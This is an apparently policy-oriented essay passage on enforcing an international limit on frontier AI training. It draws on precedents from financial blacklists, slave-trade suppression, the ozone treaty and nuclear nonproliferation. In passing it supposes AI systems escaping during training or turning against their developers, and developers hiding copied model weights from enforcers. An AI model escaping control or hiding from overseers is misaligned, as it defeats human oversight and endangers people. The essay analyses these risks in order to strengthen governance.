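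FATF publishes the names of countries that fall short. The "grey list" names those that have agreed to fix their problems by a deadline, and the "black list" names the worst cases. FATF has no power to punish a country on the grey list and doesn't ask banks to be stricter with customers from that country. Many banks are stricter anyway, because a bank that handles dirty money risks large fines in New York or London. They ask for more documents, delay payments or close accounts, and ordinary businesses in the listed country start complaining to their government.

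Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries tend to have other problems that would drive investors away, and the paper's method adjusts for these only imperfectly. For an economy of $50 billion, the estimated reduction would be $3.8 billion. Losing investment isn't the same as losing income, but the sum is large compared with the $1 billion that a host might gain from an AI start-up in the earlier example.

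Governments also respond to being listed. FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, and had removed all of them by 2006 after they changed their laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make the financing of terrorism a crime, and attributed much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors. Pakistan, which had pardoned Khan, spent more than four years on the grey list from 2018 and had to complete 34 tasks to get off it. During that time, its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. Saeed founded the militant group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and had lived fairly openly in Pakistan for years.

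New laws don't always change what happens in practice. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but many still applied them poorly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* (2014) tested compliance more directly. The three researchers posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries, asking to set up an anonymous company. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for the proper identification that international rules require. Firms in well-known tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States.

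That result suggests that years of pressure had changed how the havens behaved, so similar pressure may work on AI havens. But it works less well on states that banks can't avoid or have already cut off. FATF's own assessors found in 2016 that the United States was failing to make companies disclose their real owners, yet FATF never put the country on its list. Banks can shun a small economy, but they can't do without the dollar. North Korea has been on the blacklist for more than a decade, but it was already cut off from most foreign banks and had little access left to lose.

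FATF therefore works on unwilling countries that depend on foreign money and aren't powerful enough to ignore its list. Many of the places where the start-up in case (b) might go fit that description. An AI version would list states that let developers use large unmonitored clusters. The cloud companies and chip sellers that Luo wants to regulate would fill the role of the banks, refusing or closely checking customers from listed countries. The certification plan of Trager and colleagues has a similar aim but relies on governments to cut off trade. Private companies may act sooner, because each faces its own fines and doesn't have to wait for a diplomatic agreement.

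Cloud companies will check whether their customers are training dangerous models only if a powerful state threatens them with the kind of fines that banks face. Banks fear the American authorities, who have fined several of them more than a billion dollars each. No government imposes comparable penalties on a cloud company whose customer trains a dangerous model. It might be quicker to extend the existing rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which already cover the financing of terrorism and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. FATF's members could add the financing of forbidden AI. Banks would then have to look for it, although a payment for chips looks much the same whatever the buyer plans to do with them.

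Like certification, a list wouldn't do much about the secret group in case (d). It also wouldn't sway Washington or Beijing if either was protecting the large company in case (a). Even against a small haven, it might be too slow. Pakistan took more than four years to satisfy FATF, while the start-up might need only a little over three to match Grok 4.

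## Precedents for enforcing cooperation among states with different aims

Pakistan jailed Hafiz Saeed while it was trying to get off a financial grey list. It needed foreign money, which gave it a reason to cooperate even without sharing the aims of the governments that listed it. An AI agreement would also have to deal with governments that care little about its purpose, and some of them would be much stronger than Pakistan. Britain faced reluctant governments when it tried to end the Atlantic slave trade, and rich countries faced them when they banned chemicals that poorer countries wanted to use. The nuclear powers still face them in countries that want nuclear weapons.

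### Britain and the slave trade

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, at great cost. British ships had carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes how the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to stop within twenty years, but rejected treaty terms that would have kept slavers from using their flags.

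British captains trying to suppress the slave trade couldn't board a foreign ship in peacetime unless its flag state agreed, a limit that governments later faced with pirate radio. Britain therefore asked each country for a right of mutual search, which let either navy stop ships flying the other's flag. It also asked for Courts of Mixed Commission, in which officials from both countries would try the captured ships, and for the power to condemn a ship that was obviously equipped to carry slaves, even if none were on board.

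Most governments resisted, and some suspected that Britain wanted to control world shipping. France accepted mutual search in 1831, but the searches angered the French so much that the two countries suspended the agreement in 1845. Slavers switched to whatever flag was still safe, often the American one. Between 1811 and 1850 they shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade. In the late 1840s Britain had about thirty warships off West Africa, but slave exports from the region still rose to more than 78,000 a year, close to the record. Britain was partly to blame, because in 1846 it had stopped favouring sugar from its own colonies, and planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to meet the new demand.

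Historians usually estimate that the Royal Navy freed about 150,000 people during its whole campaign against the slave trade, equal to only about 7% of the 2.1 million shipped between 1811 and 1850. The trade ended when the importing countries stopped letting slaves in, and Britain forced some of them to do so. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. By September Brazil had decided to enforce its own ban on imports, which it had ignored for nearly twenty years. British officials estimated that about 54,000 slaves arrived in Brazil in 1849 and only about 3,000 in 1851.

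The British navy may not have been the only reason Brazil's slave trade ended. Brazil had just had a yellow fever epidemic, which many people blamed on slave ships, and some landowners feared revolts if more Africans arrived. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that later generations have mythologized the British campaign, and that liberals should learn from it to use force sparingly.

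Force also worked only on weaker countries. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check whether suspected slavers were entitled to fly the American flag, and in 1858 it started searching ships in Cuban waters. It backed down both times when the Americans objected. The United States accepted mutual search only in 1862, after the southern slave states had left the Union. France had freed its colonial slaves after its revolution in 1848. So Britain could coerce Portugal and Brazil, but it had to wait for politics to change in the United States and France, which could fight back. Cuba, the last big importer, stopped in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

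They estimate that the campaign cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. Ships, diplomats and courts accounted for only 0.05%. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost because it had stopped and others hadn't:

| Loss to Britain, 1808–1867 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods sold to slavers | 0.55% |
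| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05% |

(The lines add up to 1.95%, but Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78%. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, which their total may omit.) In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, the same percentages would be about $15 billion a year for policing and more than $500 billion for everything else. Inspectors may therefore be a small part of the cost of an AI agreement compared with the business its members would give up, especially if others took it over.

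Britain kept paying for the patrols largely because of its voters. Protestants outside the Church of England made up about 21% of the electorate after 1832, and many of them cared more about slavery than about which party won. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so either could lose an election without them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that support for the patrols was mainly ideological. An AI agreement could appeal to self-preservation, which is a more common motive. But it might have to last for decades, and governments would need voters who still cared about it after years without a catastrophe.

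### Trade limits, money and CFC-11

The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 used trade and money to persuade others to join. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals found in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had made most of the CFCs. China and India wanted to give their people refrigerators and saw no reason to pay more to fix a problem that others had caused.

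Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and to restrict imports of products that contained them. A country that refused to join would lose foreign suppliers of the chemicals and foreign customers for its refrigerators. A manufacturer would also gain little by moving to a country outside the treaty, because it couldn't easily sell to members from there. Countries that hadn't joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that they followed the treaty's rules anyway.

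The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund to cover the additional cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined in the next two years. IANS's *India highlights commitment to Montreal protocol at OEWG48* (2026) calls the protocol one of the few treaties that every country has ratified. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the protocol.

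This cost little compared with suppressing the slave trade. The fund's record budget, for 2024–2026, was $965 million, or about $320 million a year from all the donors together. Its future funding is less certain. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reports that technical advisers estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that members agreed in November on $695 million. That would be a cut of 28%, but the figure may be the previous budget with two digits swapped by mistake.

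Under the protocol, countries report their own production, and according to these reports the world had stopped making CFCs by the start of 2010. One of them, CFC-11, still leaks from old foam and cooling equipment. Scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster once production had ended, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, announced that emissions had risen. The most likely explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 again. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* gives the original estimate as an increase of more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25% above the average for 2002–2012.

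Remote monitoring stations could measure total CFC-11 emissions but not where they came from. Two stations closer to the source, on the Japanese island of Hateruma and at Gosan in South Korea, helped to find it. They recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Researchers then used weather data to simulate where that air had come from. As they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, which was 40–60% of the global rise.

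Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Years | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, give or take 6,000. Two independent networks of stations recorded the decline. The change is more certain than the yearly global totals, whose ranges overlap, because much of the uncertainty is about how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, which affects the estimates for every year in a similar way.

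China had tightened its enforcement after the discovery, and Montzka and colleagues think this is probably part of the explanation. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions that the authorities had closed some illegal plants, and that journalists and campaigners had already reported Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11. But official inspections found little illegal production compared with the measured increase. Some producers may have stopped before anyone identified them. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the global increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

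The wind carried this evidence to Japan and South Korea, so the scientists could collect it without China's permission. Once they had published it, the Chinese government could act without admitting that it had known anything. That response is close to what Chayes and Chayes would expect from a government that meant to comply but had failed to control its companies. A government running the plants itself might have reacted very differently.

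But about five years passed between the first increase and the announcement, and manufacturers may have produced 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year in that time. Much of it is probably still in insulating foam and will leak out for decades. Montzka and colleagues expect limited damage to the ozone layer if the decline lasts.

A legal exemption in the Montreal Protocol may do more harm than the cheating did. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed only 0.5% would escape. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* summarises a 2026 study that puts the likely figure at 3.6%, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by six to eleven years. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make a similar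 mistake by exempting kinds of training that later turn out to matter.

### The nuclear bargain and North Korea

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons and could keep them, but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they weren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs either.

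In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The treaty doesn't fully explain why other countries have no nuclear weapons, because many had American or Soviet protection and little need for weapons of their own.

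North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It announced that it would leave the treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, for which it had bought technology from the Khan network. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, tested a bomb in October 2006 and had carried out five more tests by September 2017.

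The inspectors had therefore given governments fourteen years' warning of the first test. The United States considered bombing the main nuclear site in 1994, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. UN sanctions after 2006 made North Korea poorer but didn't make it disarm, partly because China didn't want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea's leaders seem to have believed that the bomb would keep them in power, and nobody offered a reward or threatened a penalty that mattered more to them than staying in power.

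### The strikes on Iran

Iran stayed in the treaty and has always denied wanting a bomb, but it enriched uranium far beyond what a power station needs. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran began breaking its limits the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

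On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme, but the Pentagon estimated in July that they had set it back by one to two years.

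The attacks also ended most inspections. Until then, inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily and knew the size of the stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram. In November 2026 they still didn't know where it was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium and that the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

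None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that printed the agency's November report, points out in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) that the report shows only that the agency can't verify what Iran has. Grossi said in June that the stockpile was widely thought to be where it was before the attacks.

The strikes didn't settle the dispute either. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026. The heavy fighting died down in April, but there was still no nuclear deal in November. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, published by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that 23 of the 35 board members voted for the referral, while Russia, China and Niger voted against. MIRI's draft would need China's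 agreement for every such decision.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The strikes partly support that view, because two governments were willing to bomb another country's laboratories to prevent a danger that hadn't yet materialised. The strikes also destroyed equipment that would take time to replace, and Iran isn't known to have built a bomb since.

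Critics reply that the attacks punished a country that had stayed in the treaty and still admitted inspectors, whereas North Korea left, tested a bomb and has not been attacked. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, complained that the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented more strikes. Other governments could conclude that building a weapon secretly and quickly is safer than negotiating. Israel, which began the attacks, has never joined the treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so it was enforcing a rule it doesn't accept itself.

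Iran hasn't left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty yet. The treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice, a quarter of what MIRI's draft would require. On 23 November 2026, the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

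The strikes are therefore a better precedent for delaying a project than for getting a country to comply. They probably delayed Iran's program, but by the shorter of the Pentagon's two estimates, that delay ended in the summer of 2026. The case for the strikes would be stronger if the attackers had used that time to get the inspectors back in. Iran might have a bomb by now if nobody had attacked, but no one can test that.

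### What moved unwilling states

Iran's delegate to the Montreal Protocol meeting in Kigali that same November called for stronger international cooperation to protect the ozone layer, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*. A government considering leaving one treaty can still be a willing member of another, so its cooperation depends more on what each agreement requires than on its general attitude to international law.

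| | Slave trade | Ozone layer | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aims differed | Countries that imported slaves or sheltered slavers under their flags | Developing countries that wanted cheap refrigeration | States that felt safer with a bomb |
| Lever | Treaties, searches, courts and naval force | Trade limits, money and extra time | Peaceful technology and inspections, then sanctions and force |
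| Ease of detection | Easy once a patrol could board, hard under a protected flag | Total easy to measure, source slow to find | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones |
| Cost to those who complied | 1.78% of British national income a year | Fairly low, because substitutes existed | Low for most, high for states without powerful allies |
| Result | Ended after sixty years | Almost complete phase-out, with a large violation that later shrank | Nine nuclear states, one of them a former member |

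Developing countries gave up CFCs because they wanted only what CFCs could do, and richer countries paid for substitutes. Brazil wanted slaves, and yielded when a much stronger navy was burning ships in its harbours. North Korea is the worrying case for AI, because money and sanctions might not be enough to dissuade a government that thought superintelligence would guarantee its survival. Such a government could be easier to persuade than North Korea if it believed that superintelligence might turn against it, a danger that nuclear weapons don't pose.

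### The commercial value of AI

The ozone fund's record budget of $965 million is one thousandth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. A fund that compensated companies and countries for giving up more advanced AI would have to be far larger, and donors already struggle to finance the ozone fund. Chemical manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other products and keep their customers. Under MIRI's draft, AI companies could keep selling their existing models but would have no substitute for the next generation.

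Countries that gave up the slave trade lost business to those that didn't. In the 35 years after Britain's ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. A haven for AI developers could attract investors in the same way. Trade limits like those in the Montreal Protocol would reduce this advantage if members refused both to sell the haven chips and to buy its AI services. They would work less well against a developer that expected its AI system to let it do without customers.

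Access to peaceful nuclear technology made the Non-Proliferation Treaty attractive, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Rewarding a cooperative country with a data centre would carry a similar risk, because the country could later use the chips for forbidden AI training. Members of an AI agreement could reduce that risk by keeping the chips in monitored facilities and letting the country use them over the internet.

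### What outsiders can see

Britain's power to condemn ships fitted out to carry slaves, even if none were on board, is a useful model. MIRI's draft uses the same idea when it limits clusters of chips, because a cluster is easier to find than proof of what somebody trained on it. But AI chips have many more innocent uses than a slave ship's special fittings did.

A training run emits nothing that a station in another country could measure the way Gosan measured CFC-11. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a large data centre, but not what it was doing. The emissions from Shandong and Hebei were detectable partly because many factories together leaked thousands of tonnes. Governments that relied on detecting such large totals could easily miss a single secret group.

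A finished model is even harder to find than enriched uranium. Iran's missing 440 kilograms would fit in a few vehicles, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Its owner can also copy it. An attack on a data centre would stop a training run, but the developer could resume it on other chips if it had saved copies elsewhere. The attackers might then lose track of the model, as happened with Iran's uranium.

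### Whether one violation is enough

All three earlier efforts could do a lot of good while falling well short of complete success. Each time the navy stopped a slave ship, it kept the captives from a life on a plantation, even if the next ship got through. Ozone damage depends on the total quantity of chemicals released, so several years of illegal CFC-11 did limited harm. The nuclear treaty has survived even though one of its about 190 members left and tested a weapon, and most people would call one such case in 56 years a good record.

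An AI agreement with the same record could fail if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single superintelligence would kill everyone. Sixty years of gradual progress, like Britain's, would be no use if somebody built one in the tenth year. If people could control a superintelligence, or defend themselves against one, a violation would be more like North Korea's bomb, which is very dangerous but which the rest of the world has so far lived with. How reassuring the precedents are therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, a question that divides governments and developers.

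Enforcers might still have time to act after a developer breaks the agreement and before it builds a superintelligence. Iran first exceeded its 3.67% enrichment limit in 2019 and took almost two years to reach 60%, and inspectors reported each step. Scher and colleagues say they chose a conservative limit on training because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Grok 4's training used 500 times more compute than the limit, and it wasn't a superintelligence. A developer might have to break the rules many times, on a growing scale, before it built one.

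That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling by two-thirds each year, then in a little under six years a developer could match Grok 4 without exceeding the limit. To keep the original margin, the coalition would by then have to lower the limit to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in three days. Uranium controls don't have this problem, because a bomb needs roughly as much uranium now as it did in 1970.

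## Whether enforcement must be global, and what it risks

If someone with sixteen chips could break a limit in three days, the limit would have to apply in very many places. Governments could each regulate their own companies, or the United States and China could agree to bind theirs. A group of states could use its control over chips or markets to pressure other countries. The most ambitious arrangement would include every country and give a central body the power to enforce the rules itself.

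### Four degrees of coverage

National regulation works best on the large company in case (a), if its government has passed a law. In September the American companies instead signed a voluntary accord, in which they said they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of binding security agreements between the US government and companies argues that any government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should". Even a strict national law wouldn't reach the start-up once it had moved abroad, or assure one government that its rival was being equally strict.

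An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every company at the frontier and provide some of that assurance. It would not cover the start-up in a third country, or any volunteers or secret groups outside the two countries. If the United States and China also refused to sell chips to third countries, they would be acting as a club and could reach the start-up through its suppliers.

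If every state joined, there would be no legal havens, and every volunteer would live in a state that had promised to stop them. The online essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes one form of central enforcement, in which all the specialised chips used to train and run large AIs would be kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

| Coverage | (a) Large company | (b) Start-up in a haven | (c) Volunteers | (d) Secret group |
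|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Closed at home, open elsewhere | Open | Open abroad | Open abroad, hard to find at home |
| US–China agreement | Closed, unless its government protects it | Open, unless both deny it chips | Open in other countries | Open in other countries, hard to find in these two |
| Club | Closed in member states, under pressure elsewhere | Short of chips or customers | Mostly open | Mostly open |
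| Universal, with central enforcement | Closed, unless its host is too strong to overrule | Closed | Closed in law, hard to police | Still hard to find |

The last column hardly improves from top to bottom. Wider membership deals with governments that are unwilling to act, but the secret group's host government may be willing and not know the group exists. Foreign inspectors and shared intelligence might help. The argument that enforcement must be global is much stronger for the start-up and the volunteers.

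Universal agreement also takes a long time. The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that a UN group of experts on cyberspace first met in 2004 and produced its 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour in 2015. One norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, which places little obligation on a state that doesn't know about such acts. Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, finds that the sharpest disagreement is between rich and poor countries.

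The draft treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares published with their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would take effect even if some states did not join. According to Article I, a single superintelligence built by a non-party state would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and members would have to treat it accordingly.

### Acting for the world through the chip supply

Few countries can make advanced chips or the equipment for making them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States could together decide who gets frontier hardware without other countries' agreement. They could keep a start-up in a haven short of chips without the haven's consent or inspectors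 on its territory.

How much time this would buy depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose an outsider's chips would need *Y* years to repeat Grok 4's training run today. If the required compute falls to a third each year, the outsider could do the job in one year after waiting

ln *Y* ÷ ln 3 years.

With 1,000 H100s the run takes about 32 years today, so the wait is 3.2 years. With 100 H100s the wait is 5.3 years, and with 16 it is 6.9 years. Each tenfold cut in an outsider's chips adds only about two years to the wait. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, which Scher suggested might be possible for developers who are catching up, a tenfold cut would add less than seven months.

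Without algorithmic progress, the same cut would permanently make the run take ten times as long, but a club can't stop research in other countries by controlling their chips. Smuggling and existing chip stocks would weaken the controls further.

The other difficulty is China, whose open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the Indian Express. A regime that covers only Western developers would not reach these models. A club could probably hold back a new frontier developer for several years, and for longer if China joined and withheld its own chips. But China would join only if the two governments had already reached much of the agreement that the club was supposed to make unnecessary.

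### Selling only to developers that follow the rules

Countries that don't make chips or frontier models still buy AI services. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet agreed safety requirements. These would include testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want the countries to agree on red lines for frontier AI ahead of a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

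The idea has some political support. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries to require risk assessments before release and create an international agency to oversee frontier AI. But India, the largest country on LaForge and Orr's list, did not sign a call by 20 countries and the EU to keep AI under human control.

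Foreign governments have some influence over the large company in case (a), even if its own government refuses to regulate it, because they control access to their markets. They have much less influence over the others, because the volunteers give their models away, the secret group has nothing to sell, and the start-up may expect superintelligence to make customers unnecessary. The auditors' test also comes too late to stop a system from escaping during training.

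Some analysts doubt that middle powers have much influence even over large companies. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the pursuit of leverage and global governance unrealistic. Leicht would rather see safety advocates in middle powers work on how their own countries use AI. Brookings likewise recommends a modest collective effort that preserves some bargaining power, since no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole industry.

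Forethought, a research group, thinks middle powers could bargain with the United States by supplying chips in return for access to frontier AI. They would also hold kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew that access. Forethought expects this to become a serious option only after governments recognise what superintelligence means for their security. An American president who objects to "globalist regulation" seems unlikely to agree to it before then.

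### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Chip controls rely on a dangerous system needing many chips. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology able to destroy civilisation took almost no resources to build. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never build one, but a few would, and cities would soon be destroyed.

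Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
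- The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems.
- People's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

If the easy bomb existed, states would need preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. They would also need global governance to make every state provide it, because one lax state could be the source of the bomb. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a device that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras, microphones, and software that alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He discusses how such a system could entrench tyranny, and he doesn't recommend it.

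The hypothesis applies to AI only if, among other conditions, a small group could build the technology. No small group can build superintelligence at present, though better algorithms might change that.

A disaster also requires somebody to use the technology, and with AI, a developer who wrongly thinks the system is safe is enough. This is closer to another kind of vulnerability that Bostrom describes, in which people accidentally cause a disaster because a technology has a hidden danger. His example is the physicists who, before the first nuclear test, had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

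The case for global enforcement also requires that defenders be unable to cope with the attack. Bostrom assumes this in his easy bomb scenario, but whether it holds for AI is an open question and depends on what the developer has built.

Finally, the case for global enforcement assumes that policing and global governance are the right remedy. Governments may do better to keep the number of capable people small. Suppose that each year one in 100,000 of the people who could build a catastrophic system tries to. If a million people could build it, there would be ten attempts a year. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would leave about a 1% chance of disaster each year, or 55% over eighty years. If only a thousand people could build it, there would be one attempt a century on average, and police who stopped just 90% would leave a risk of about 8% over the same period. Limits on chips and research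 are meant to keep the number of capable people small. If they fail, probably no government could police well enough.

Global governance might also be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. A world authority strong enough to stop every small group could also stop its opponents, and no outside country could shelter them or overthrow it. People who think a catastrophic technology is unlikely to arrive, and point out that none has so far, have good reason not to accept the risk of such an authority in advance. Bostrom replies that humanity has been lucky so far, which is hard to test.

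### Watching chips and watching people

Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that critics exaggerate how much surveillance an agreement would need. He compares the chip rules in Plan A with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies must store them securely and enter each sale in a database. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and most people never notice the rules.

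Plan A would treat chip factories, their customers and data centres in much the same way. Alexander suggests that AI chipmaking would go from about as regulated as the average American industry to among the most regulated 5%. His own guess was lower, and an expert he consulted supplied the higher figure. He adds that the Trump administration imposed some similar rules in January 2026, including checks on chipmakers' customers, and that hardly anyone complained.

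He accepts that the plan has drawbacks. It would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and might one day require a tax on consumer electronics or a redesign of their chips. Controlled medicines also sometimes run short, and doctors and patients lose time to paperwork.

The comparison is limited because rules on medicines can work even if some pills reach people without a prescription, while a single leak might defeat an agreement on superintelligence. Alexander himself mentions the unannounced police raids and drug cartels that came with the ban on cocaine. Chips resemble Xanax more than cocaine as long as only a few giant factories can make them and most users don't need them.

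That could change as training takes less compute. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. If the compute needed for the same model falls by two-thirds each year, that share would drop to 0.2–0.4% after three years. Regulators would then have to take ordinary devices into account, or accept that they couldn't stop the volunteers in case (c).

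The comparison with the rules for Xanax also covers only Plan A. Under MIRI's draft, officials would also monitor researchers and restrict what they publish, whereas pharmacists don't have to tell the government where their former colleagues have gone. For the next few years, then, officials would monitor mainly companies under the chip rules but individuals under the research rules, and only the chip rules resemble those for Xanax.

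### Who would control the enforcers

Whoever enforces the limits would also influence who gets powerful AI. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would at first make every decision together. Large companies might welcome rules that shut out competitors, and regulators would depend on those companies for expertise.

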